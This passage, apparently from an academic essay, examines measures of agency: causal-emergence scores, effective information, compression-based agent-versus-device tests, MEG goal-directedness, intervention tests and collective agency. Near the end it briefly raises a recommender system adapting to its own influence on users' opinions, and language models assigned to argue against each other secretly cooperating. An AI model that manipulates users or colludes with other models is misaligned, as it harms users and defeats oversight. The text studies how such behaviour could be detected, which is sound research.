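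The third step has a more fundamental problem, because a table of transitions between whole states does not determine what the subsystems are. Renaming the states can turn coordinated parts into unconnected ones without changing the table, as with the two bits whose parity persists. A preference for simple networks might single out one set of subsystems, but then the agents the method finds would depend on how heavily it penalises complexity.

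The argument from selection has a gap as well. The draft defines a system's causal power as the share of uncertainty about the future that the system's state removes:

causal power = I(future;system) / H(future).

This measures only prediction, so even a barometer has causal power over the weather.

Another proposal is an algorithm that searches for boundaries in unlabelled recordings without using effective information. It discards inactive variables and groups the rest by their mutual information. It then tests whether each group is independent of everything outside it, given the group's present state, including its boundary. The test allows a little remaining dependence because some information leaks across real boundaries. If the groups fail, the algorithm tries again with fewer, larger groups. Once they pass, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

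The algorithm was tested on simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment, where the correct answer was known. It tended to merge agents that shared resources or interacted closely. It also misclassified variables that rarely changed, and it treated separate devices that always did the same thing, such as identical solar panels, as a single agent. These are serious problems for language models, which often run as many copies that receive similar instructions. In the guessing game, ten players who all follow the midpoint rule and get the same feedback behave much like the solar panels. The algorithm might classify them as one agent because they act alike, which is also why they fail at the game.

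### Before scoring a deployed system

Suppose a company runs a planning model, several worker models, a search tool and a shared to-do list, and wants to know whether they form one agent. To compute a score, the analyst must choose what counts as a part, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not supply that choice. The choice can change the result. If a lasting instruction on the to-do list coordinates two workers, much as the operator coordinates the two coins, the workers may have synergy that disappears once the list counts as a part. The analyst could also treat each attention head as a part, but that would answer a different question, about the models' internal workings.

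The time step could be a token, a tool call or a completed message. A step that is too short misses influence between models that wait for one another's replies. The choice of step also affects how results are interpreted. If a group alternates between too high and too low, its present error predicts the opposite error one round later and the same error two rounds later, and both count as information. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend reporting results for at least one other time step.

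The score also depends on which activity is recorded and how the analyst turns it into variables. A system that handles routine requests all week may behave differently on a long project, so the recordings have to cover the conditions the claim is about. Recording only the size of an attention head's output, for example, discards its content, and recording head activity at all requires access to the model's internals.

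Messages may be easier to obtain for systems that communicate in text. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) measure influence between speakers by hiding one speaker's earlier messages from a language model and checking how much worse it predicts the other's next message. In 300 conversations about donating to charity, persuaders' messages supplied 1.70 bits per token about their partners' replies, while the partners' messages supplied only 0.05 about the persuaders' replies. A similar test could show which models in a team influence which others.

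Goodall and colleagues also studied essays in which several premises support a claim. They calculated what the premises jointly predict about the claim minus the sum of what each predicts alone. The average fell as premises were added, from −0.34 bits per token with two to −1.41 with four. As with Ψ, this total can be negative even when there is synergy. With exactly two premises, a PID found positive synergy of 0.32 on average.

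Finally, a score needs a baseline. Riedl and Rosas advise testing the whole calculation on systems with known answers, such as copying and XOR, and comparing real data with shuffled data that preserve everything except the interaction being tested. For the company's system, one could run the same models on the same tasks but replace the messages they receive from one another with messages from an earlier run. This would keep each model's habits and the general style of the messages, but would stop the models from responding to one another. A higher score in the real system would be evidence that interaction contributes to it. Finding out whether the models pursue a goal together would require separate behavioural tests of collective agency.

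## Does a high score show that something is an agent?

A good baseline can show that a system's parts interact, but parts can interact without forming an agent. A system can score high without being an agent, or score low despite being one.

### High scores without agents

The two bits whose parity persists nine times in ten are the simplest false positive, with an emergence capacity of 0.53 bits. Their parity tends to persist whether it is even or odd, and if someone changed it, the new parity would persist just as well. An agent trying to keep the parity even would correct it whenever it became odd.

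A glider in the Game of Life looks more like an agent, but it moves the same way whatever lies ahead of it, and a collision often destroys it. The macro feature that passed the Ψ test recorded only which types of pattern were present, so the score did not apply to any individual glider. Rosas and colleagues do not call these patterns agents but use them as an analogy, wondering whether thoughts might follow their own laws as gliders follow their own rules of collision.

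A flock's centre of mass somewhat influences the simulated birds, because each bird steers towards it. But the centre is only an average of positions, and no rule in the simulation makes the flock go anywhere in particular, so the centre does not deserve to be called an agent, though the birds may.

These results are acceptable if agency comes in degrees and even two bits have a little of it. Pigozzi and Levin describe a continuum from minimal active matter to conventionally intelligent agents. On that view, a trivial system can reasonably have a positive score, but the scores should at least rank systems in a sensible order.

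### A backup memory that scores zero

Suppose a robot has two possible aims, exploring and returning to its charger, and stores its current aim as a single bit. For safety, it keeps copies of the bit in three memory units. The bit's value persists over time, and both values are equally likely.

Take the stored aim as the macro feature V. It predicts 1 bit of its own future, but so does each unit, so

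Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −2.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive, but the synergy here is also zero. The three units together predict 1 bit, and any one of them predicts that same bit alone, so combining them adds nothing.

Now suppose the robot stores its aim as the parity of the three units. At every step it rewrites the units at random but keeps their parity the same. No unit predicts anything alone and the three together predict 1 bit, so Ψ and the emergence capacity are both 1. This design is fragile, because a single faulty unit reverses the robot's aim. With three copies, the other two units could outvote the faulty one. The two robots behave identically as long as nothing breaks, but the parity robot scores 1 and the robot with three copies scores 0.

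Real memory units make mistakes, which complicates the result. If the robot with three copies takes a majority vote at every step and writes the winner back to all the units, each unit may record it wrongly. The capacity in this case, with minimum mutual information as the redundancy formula, is as follows.

| Error rate of each unit | Chance that the majority changes in one step | All three units predict | One unit predicts | Emergence capacity |
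|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the units make errors, their vote carries more information than any single unit, so the score is positive. The measure is arguably detecting a real form of cooperation. But if an engineer fits better units, the robot's aim becomes steadier and the score falls towards zero.

Hoel's version 2.0 gives a better result for this memory. With error-free voting, four of the eight states lead to three 0s and the other four lead to three 1s. The score is 1/3 for the separate states and 1 when they are grouped by majority, so the memory shows clear emergence. In the original account, effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no emergence.

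In defense of the unique-information account, the memory is only one component, and the rest of the robot may have plenty of synergy. But researchers usually record only some of a system's components, and a low score for those is weak evidence about whether the whole system is an agent.

### The same system with different parts

The score also depends on how the analyst divides the system. For example, the analyst can describe the two-bit parity system by its parity, P, and its right bit, R, instead of by its two bits.

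With this division, P alone predicts all 0.531 bits of the future. R adds nothing for someone who knows P, so

I(R;X′|P) = 0.

This quantity is the unique information of R plus the synergy of P and R. Neither can be negative under the assumptions of Rosas and colleagues, so both are zero and the emergence has disappeared, although nothing in the system has changed.

Changing how we describe a system can also create emergence. If a system consists of a bit that keeps its value nine times in ten and an unrelated coin that someone tosses at every step, it has no emergence when we record the bit and the coin. If we instead record the coin and whether the bit matches it, the same system has an emergence capacity of 0.531 bits.

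Rosas and colleagues accept this dependence and leave open how the capacity changes with the division. Their example is scalp recordings, in which each electrode mixes signals from several sources in the brain. An analyst who treats electrodes as parts could get a different answer from one who first separates the sources.

They also suggest that a system whose capacity stays above zero for "all reasonable microscopic partitions" might have a stronger type of emergence. This requirement would exclude the parity system, the theory's standard example of emergence, if describing it by P and R is reasonable. But it would not exclude two unrelated coins lying untouched on a table. However we label the coins' four states with two bits, each bit persists and predicts 1 bit of the future, while the pair predicts 2, so the capacity under minimum mutual information is always 1 bit.

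A better reply is to choose the parts by what we can physically change separately. If we can turn over one coin without touching the other, we have a reason to treat each coin as a part. Changing the right bit while keeping the parity fixed means changing both bits, so P and R are less natural parts. The same reasoning supports treating cells as parts, because they have membranes and a biologist can often alter one at a time. It helps less with artificial neural networks, because a program can change any mixture of neurons as easily as it changes one.

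Whether a robot is an agent should not depend on how someone labels its states. A score that depends on the labels can be at most evidence of agency, and only if there is an independent reason for the choice of parts.

### Predictive power without control

A recording can show that a system's present state predicts its future without showing that the system has any control over that future. The operator's two coins are an example, because the operator's decision is the hidden common cause of their present and future states.

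They can be compared with two coins in a machine. Every minute, the machine checks whether the coins match, tosses the first one again, and places the second to restore the earlier match or mismatch. Recordings of the two pairs would have exactly the same statistics, so every score calculated from them would be the same.

If someone turns over one coin, the operator ignores the change, but the machine reads the altered coins and keeps the new relation between them from then on. The machine's coins therefore have 1 bit of effective information, while the operator's have none.

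Rosas and colleagues assume that the analyst observes the whole system, and they list hidden variables as a problem for future work. One remedy they mention uses Takens's theorem, under which a long enough history of the recorded variables can sometimes stand in for the missing ones. A longer history would not help with the coins, because the present pair already shows what the operator decided. The pair does not show whether that decision produced the match or the match is sustaining itself.

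The effect of changing a macro feature may depend on which parts the experimenter changes, which is the problem Eberhardt and Lee raise for total cholesterol. An experimenter can check for this by making the same macro change in different ways. Turning over either coin in the machine changes the parity, and the effect on the later parity is the same whichever coin is turned.

Even a successful intervention would not establish agency. It could rule out hidden causes, but a system can influence its own future just by having memory. The machine's coins do this, and so does a light switch that stays where someone leaves it.

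### A symptom of causal power

Pigozzi and Levin call causal emergence "one symptom of causal power", by which they mean a composite system's ability to drive later events, but they do not equate it with agency. They reason that an agent's parts must coordinate for it to act as a unit, and that this coordination leaves a statistical trace. They cite the studies of gene networks and brain-injured patients as evidence.

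A high score is evidence of agency only if agents score high more often than other systems do. Suppose 90% of agents and 60% of other systems score high. If one system in ten is an agent, a high score raises the probability that a system is an agent from 10% to only about 14%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and finding them would require scoring a broad sample of agents and non-agents. But parity bits, flocks and untouched coins score high, which suggests that high scores are common among non-agents.

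Pigozzi and Levin's own simulation of early chemistry gives another reason to doubt that a high score shows agency. The height of the spikes in causal emergence did not correlate significantly with how much a cluster replicated. Replication was more common when the spikes came later (a correlation of 0.66) and further apart (0.71). This suggests that the timing of the spikes is more informative than their height.

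A system can also have causal power without being an agent. A hurricane, for example, is a composite system that causes later events, but few people would call it an agent.

### Is emergence necessary for purpose?

In an online discussion of "Agent Above, Atom Below", Hoel wrote that "causal emergence can occur without purposive behavior", but that purposive behaviour probably could not exist without causal emergence. On this view, a high score does not prove that something is an agent, but a lack of any causal emergence would probably rule it out.

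The effective-information account suggests a reason to think a high score does show that something is an agent. A system with a purpose tends to reach the same end from many starting points. This makes its detailed states degenerate, and grouping them can remove the degeneracy.

Thermostats are a problem for this argument because the better they work, the less causal structure the room's temperature has under the theory. Suppose a perfect thermostat brings a room to 20° in one step, whatever the temperature was before. The starting temperature then makes no difference to what follows, so effective information is zero however we group the temperatures. Version 2.0 also gives a score of zero at every scale.

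Hoel connects purpose with causal paths that run through an agent's surroundings, so he could reply that the system should include the thermostat's dial. In a simple example, the dial has two settings, the room has four possible temperatures, and each setting always produces its own temperature. Grouping the eight combined states by dial setting raises the version 2.0 score from 1/3 to 1. But effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no emergence under the original theory, which Hoel was defending at the time.

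The arithmetic would be the same for any system, however complex, that always reached one of two equally common targets in a single step, so the argument holds even if a thermostat is too simple to have purposes. The claim that purpose requires emergence therefore looks more plausible under version 2.0, but only if the analyst includes whatever sets the target.

### Organisation that maintains itself

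*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) starts from three requirements for agency rather than from a measure of prediction. An agent must be an identifiable individual, be the source of what it does, and act according to a goal or norm of its own. The last requirement excludes epileptic seizures, which originate inside a person but are not actions.

Barandiaran distinguishes two broad types of emergence. In structural emergence, many components produce a lawful pattern under given conditions, as in flocks, traffic jams and synchronised neurons. In organisational emergence, different components do different jobs that together keep the system in existence, as in a living cell. Agency can arise only from organisational emergence, though some cases fall between the two types.

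Simpler systems such as convection cells and tornadoes lack some features of agents. In a convection cell, heat from below makes a layer of liquid circulate, and the circulation helps to sustain itself, but no molecule has a specialised role. A tornado is recognisable as an individual and can destroy a town, but it can't act to keep itself going when the weather changes.

A protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, can do more. In Barandiaran's example, it runs on three reactions:

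1. A produces B and waste.
2. B produces C and a membrane molecule, M.
3. C combines with food to produce two molecules of A.

The M molecules assemble into a membrane around the reactions. If B produces them too slowly, the membrane decays. The protocell bursts if the membrane lets food in too fast, and the reactions gradually stop if food enters too slowly. Barandiaran regards these requirements as the protocell's own norms, because it must meet them to continue existing. The protocell begins to act when it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to meet these norms, for example by controlling what crosses the membrane or by moving towards food.

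Norms also separate agents from objects that merely obey physical laws. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that a bacterium can fail to move towards sugar, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

If this account is right, no calculation on recorded activity is enough to identify an agent. A computer could simulate the protocell and produce the same record of concentrations, which would get the same score. But the computer would keep running if the simulated membrane burst, so it has no stake in keeping the membrane intact.

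Critics can ask why the requirements for survival should count as norms. It is a fact about chemistry that a protocell bursts when food enters too fast, and calling this a failure assumes that the protocell ought to survive. Agents also pursue goals that threaten their survival, as people on hunger strike do. Barandiaran allows for goals that come from the organisation of behaviour instead of metabolism, which helps with such cases but weakens the connection between norms and survival.

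The account's treatment of machines is also open to challenge. Barandiaran does not take robots as a starting point because they depend on people to design and maintain them. But a chemist could design a protocell with the same organisation as a natural one, so having a designer cannot by itself prevent something from being an agent. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* compares the organisational approach with a rival dynamical one and proposes that a scientific account of agency must show that agency has a place among causes and that explanations cannot do without it.

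### Unpredictable from outside

Causal emergence gives high scores to systems that predict their own future. Azadi (2025) instead connects autonomy with limits on prediction, arguing in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that there is no general method for answering some questions about what an autonomous system will do.

Azadi calls a system autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its immediate inputs, its own internal logic helps produce its actions, and it both senses and changes its environment. Azadi argues that an autonomous system able to pursue arbitrary goals can carry out any computation. Its internal states can serve as a computer's control unit, and it can use the environment as memory by reading and writing symbols. One possible goal is to reach the end of a given program. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program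 and input, whether the program will ever stop, so no algorithm can always determine whether such an agent will reach its goal.

This doesn't have to conflict with self-prediction. A computer's present state can determine its next state, even if the only way to learn what it will do after a million steps is to run it that far.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that an agent pursues "arbitrary goals". A thermostat that switches its heater on at 18° and off at 22° satisfies the three conditions, because between those temperatures its action depends on its history, but it has only two internal states and is easy to predict. A bacterium does not pursue arbitrary goals either, so the theorem gives no reason to think its behaviour is undecidable.

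Undecidability is also weaker than everyday unpredictability. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all cases and over unlimited time, but it does not prevent someone from simulating a particular agent to predict its behaviour over the next week. Unpredictability does not imply agency either. Rule 110, a simple program that updates a row of cells, can carry out any computation and so raises undecidable questions, but it has no goals.

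### A second set of laws

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that even if a macro feature improves predictions, this is no evidence that it causes anything.

Their argument is a substitution. Suppose the next state of the parts depends on both their present state X and a macro feature V. Since V is a function of X, which we can write as b(X), it drops out:

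X′ = p(X,V) = p(X,b(X)).

The right-hand side contains only terms for the parts. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that V is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the causes but is not one of them. An agent must therefore have something at the higher level that can change independently of the parts.

Their "dual-laws" model supplies it. For example, a system might contain two small neural networks and an equation that holds when running them in either order gives the same result. The system measures the error in the equation and adjusts the networks' connections to reduce it. A separate list of symbols specifies which equation the networks are adjusted to satisfy. That list changes according to its own law, and each change gives the networks a new target. Ohmura and colleagues identify this law with the "I" that initiates actions.

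Ohmura's *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) argues that Kim's exclusion argument does not apply to the model because Kim does not consider a higher level made of several elements. *Causal Stance* (2026) adds that the laws at each level are not causal relationships. In the model, the causes are changes in the equations, and feedback transmits their effects to the parts.

The list of symbols creates a problem for the argument. Ohmura and colleagues say that the list does not supervene on the parts, which is why it can change independently of them. But they also say that a physical system can implement the model, so the list must be stored physically, for example in memory cells. If we call the state of those cells C and count the cells among the parts, then X and C together determine what happens next. The equation the system acts to satisfy is then a function of X and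 C, and the same substitution removes it. The higher level seemed independent only because the analyst had left out the memory, just as the coins seemed to sustain their own pattern when the recording left out the operator.

The model may also be too easy to satisfy. A timer could switch the two networks between two equations every hour. The timer follows its own law, and feedback carries its effects to the networks, so it would seem to qualify as the system's "I". But it doesn't determine meaningful goals for itself, and Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system would do so.

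## What do tests based on goals measure instead?

Barandiaran and Ohmura look for agency in how a system is organised. In another tradition, an agent is anything whose behaviour we predict best by assuming that it has goals, whatever is going on inside it.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Dennett calls this assumption the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict the system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

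In *True Believers*, an essay in the book *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth but has no notion of goals. A human who overhears someone promise on the phone to bring a guest home for dinner can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and will find the human's success miraculous. The description based on goals is no more accurate than the Martian's, but using it takes far less calculation.

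Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an internal fact about a person, like having a virus, with the view that it depends on interpretation, more like having style. Dennett's own position lies between them, because a pattern can be objectively there even if only someone who takes the right stance will notice it. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) develops this idea, and *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (2025) describes such patterns as grounded in how far data can be compressed.

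Levin takes a similar position from an experimenter's point of view. He holds that we should attribute to a system the degree of agency whose model best lets us predict and control it, and that only experiments can identify that degree. We change what a clock does by altering its parts, but we can change a thermostat's behavior by resetting its target and a dog's by rewarding it.

Usefulness may be too generous a standard, because we can also say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a "unity condition", which requires the goal to unite cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

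### Counting the bits

We can make this idea exact by using compression. Suppose an animal in a maze comes to 20 forks and turns left or right at each. If we model the turns as coin flips, recording them takes 1 bit each, or 20 bits in total. If we instead describe the animal as heading for a particular spot, picking that goal from a list of 256 takes 8 bits. Suppose knowing the goal leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty per turn, which means we can predict each turn with almost 99% accuracy. Recording the turns then takes another 2 bits. The total is 10 bits, so describing the animal as an agent saves 10 bits.

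Each bit saved doubles the odds in favour of a description. If the two descriptions were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 1,024 to 1 in favour of the goal. But the result depends on the length of the record. After five turns, the agent description takes 8.5 bits and the coin-flip description only 5, and the agent description does not become the shorter of the two until the ninth turn.

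Counting the bits needed to specify the goal also prevents a goal from scoring well just by listing the agent's turns. The goal "make exactly these 20 turns" predicts every turn perfectly, but there are 2²⁰ goals of that kind, so specifying one takes 20 bits, as many as listing the turns themselves.

Beating coin flips is weak evidence of a goal, because the goal also has to beat the best mechanical rule. If the animal turned left almost every time, we could describe its turns with the rule "always turn left". Picking that rule from a list of 16 simple rules takes 4 bits, and the turns take the same 2 bits, so the total is 6 bits, 4 fewer than with the goal.

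### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up that contest. They describe a device directly, by how it responds to inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Each hypothesis covers a whole list of possible devices or agents, and the probability it gives to the observed actions is a weighted average over its list. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

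P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game go, clearly counts as an agent, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

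Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices determined each move from the last move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle, which allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode each path, converted from the paper's nats. Fewer bits mean a better fit.

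| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The agent description allows for some incompetence, as the roundabout route shows. It also allows for a change of goal, but only because Orseau and colleagues included that possibility. When they assumed a single fixed goal, the fourth path took 132.9 bits to describe as an agent's and fewer as a device's.

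The method gave the random path a 92% probability of being a device, although both descriptions predicted the path worse than pure chance, which needs only 200 bits for 100 choices among four directions. Because the method compares only two hypotheses, one of them will look good even when both predict badly. The results also depend on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues judge a triangle that follows the walls to be a device, although an observer might say that it wants to avoid them. The method didn't test that goal, because all four goals on the list were balloons.

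If the list of devices is long enough, the distinction between agents and devices starts to blur. A device could contain a planning program, so describing any agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But the agent description carries no such penalty for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for stating a goal.

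### How strongly does behaviour point to a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log q(action | situation) − log(1/m) ) ].

Here m is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Each q is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. Taking the maximum selects the degree of success that fits best, so an agent can score well without being perfect.

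In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80%. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each move instead of 1, so the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, although it is perfectly predictable, because the cheese doesn't explain its turns. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 1 bit, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

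The score is always zero for an outcome that the system's actions cannot affect. A barometer, for example, cannot be goal-directed towards rain, although measures of predictive information can give it the highest score because its reading predicts rain.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent walks beside a cliff in a wind. One set of agents chose the best move most of the time and a random one otherwise. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 nats for the true reward but 26.1 for the best goal the search found. The gap probably arises because, in the model of a fallible agent, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, while these agents were as likely to move at random at the cliff's edge as anywhere else.

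They also made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. For perfect agents, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 with three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A general decline makes sense because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best goal found stayed above 32 throughout, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal described them better.

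MEG does not penalise complicated goals, so it needs another way to rule out trivial ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. They therefore define goals over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, and exclude the actions themselves.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

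In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue against tests that look only at what a system does, including that of Orseau and colleagues. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects on the world. Empowerment also concerns the effects of actions, but it measures what an agent could bring about, not whether the agent's choices depend on those effects.

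Their mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way one time in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times in four, going left would be the better choice, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left. The test works as follows:

1. List the variables (the mouse's move, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese) and the rule behind each one. The rule behind the move is the mouse's policy.
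2. Change one of the other rules, such as the chance of slipping, while holding the rest fixed. Give the mouse time to learn, and check whether its policy changes.
3. Repeat the change after making the move irrelevant to everything that follows. If the policy no longer responds, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the move's effects, so the move is a decision.
4. To find the goal, cut a variable off from everything it affects. If the policy still responds to changes in that variable's rule, the mouse values the variable for its own sake.

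If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice but still responds to where the cheese is. So the cheese is its goal, and its position was only a means of getting it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. For example, agents must always make the best choice for their goals, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable. They also assume that only decisions respond to changes in this way, which is close to assuming the definition.

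Under this test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, whereas the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known. Likewise, a trained neural network generally fails the test by itself but passes when combined with its training process. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By the same reasoning, much of a bacterium's agency would belong to evolution.

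The test can also correct a judgement about safety. Earlier researchers proposed that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that developers usually build such models from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, that would change the model and therefore the recommendations, so the system would be adapting to its own influence on people.

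MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, point out that the same causal model can include the rules as separate variables or leave them implicit, but the procedure in that paper finds an agent only if they are included. They avoid this problem by measuring how well goals predict ordinary variables, but acknowledge that their score may not be reliable when circumstances change.

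### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal approach to groups. It compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is a single rational agent. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions. This requires that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same probabilities as summarising the intervention first and applying it to the simpler model.

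Their main example is the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ones, so neither aims at reward itself. But if the rewards for two actions swap, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches actions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises reward.

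Two players who share a goal do not necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep doing so. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the pair is not a collective agent. The pair becomes one if each player instead chooses on the assumption that the other will respond.

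They also measured how well the idea fits a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and the researchers altered citizens' preferences, as a tax might. They then treated each country as an agent with preferences of its own and predicted the outcomes of 500 new alterations. The baseline was to predict that the alterations would have no effect.

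| Voting method | Error of the collective-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments make honesty worthwhile) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Randomly chosen dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The improvements are weaker evidence of agency than they look. A neural network set each country's preferences after every alteration, using information about all the citizens. The paper's equations imply that for any five pollution levels, some preferences produce exactly those levels. The model could therefore fit countries that had no goals, as long as their pollution was predictable. A stricter test would let each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens and check whether the model still predicted how the country responds to changes abroad. A neural network that predicted pollution directly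 would also be a better baseline than assuming no change.

Random dictatorship fails partly because nobody can predict which citizen will be in charge. Each dictator pursues a goal well, but the goal changes with every draw.

Jørgensen and colleagues recognise that anything is a perfect agent if its goal is trivial, meaning that every outcome satisfies it equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in some circumstances. That excludes the rock, but not a sensor whose calibration drifts in hot climates. The sensor's policy changes with its surroundings, and any such change is compatible with a trivial goal.

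The condition is more useful for ruling agents out. They prove that a group whose members never change their policies cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler model keeps all the detail about what the group responds to. They suggest using results like this to check that language models assigned to argue against each other are not secretly cooperating, but have not yet applied the framework to language models.

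### Four systems compared

The table compares these tests with the unique-information score. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. both discuss the thermostat and a trained policy. The other entries follow from the definitions and results described earlier.

| System | Unique-information score | Agent or device? | MEG | Does it adapt to new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 if the room's temperature never varies | Borderline | Up to 1 bit per decision for keeping to the target | Only together with its designers |
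| Stored bit | 0 as exact copies, 1 as a parity | Device | 0 for anything it cannot affect | No |
| Simulated flock | Can be positive for its centre of mass | Device, since a few steering rules suffice | Positive for staying together, about 0 for a destination | No, because the birds' rules are fixed |
| Trained policy | Depends on the neurons recorded and how they are divided | Agent, if the goal is much shorter than the weights | High for its reward, if training succeeded | Only together with its training |

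Robots that store the bit for their aim in these two ways behave identically as long as nothing breaks, so every goal-based test gives them the same result. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks agency should not depend on how a memory is built, but anyone who wants to know whether a system's parts are integrated needs a different kind of test.

The intervention test also sensibly identifies the operator who keeps two coins matching or differing as the agent. If the second coin began to flip itself over just after the operator let go of it, an operator who noticed would start placing it the other way up, whereas the coins don't adapt to anything.

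### What the tests need, and where they fail

The unique-information score requires a division into parts but no list of goals. The goal-based tests require someone to say which variables are the system's actions, which is already a large part of finding an agent. Orseau and colleagues also need lists of possible goals and devices, with a starting probability for each. For MEG, researchers must choose the outcomes that might matter and run different policies in the same environment, so a recording alone is not enough. Kenton and colleagues need to change the rules of the world one at a time and let the system learn about each change. For a group, the analyst must also decide who belongs to it and how to translate the members' actions into the actions of the whole.

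An agent can look aimless if it pursues a goal that nobody thought to test. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may then be misleadingly low, and they treat it as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide. Searching a wider class of goals reduces this risk, but makes it more likely that some contrived goal will fit by accident.

False beliefs cause a different kind of error. Someone using an out-of-date map to find a station that has moved will walk confidently to the old site. The walk looks undirected if we score it against the goal of reaching the station, and highly directed if we score it against the goal of reaching the old site, though the person doesn't want to be there. Dennett's stance handles the case easily because it includes beliefs as well as goals. Orseau and colleagues allow for an agent with an imperfect picture of its environment in their general theory,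 but in their experiments every agent knew the whole grid. The intervention test works only if the person finds out that the station has moved.
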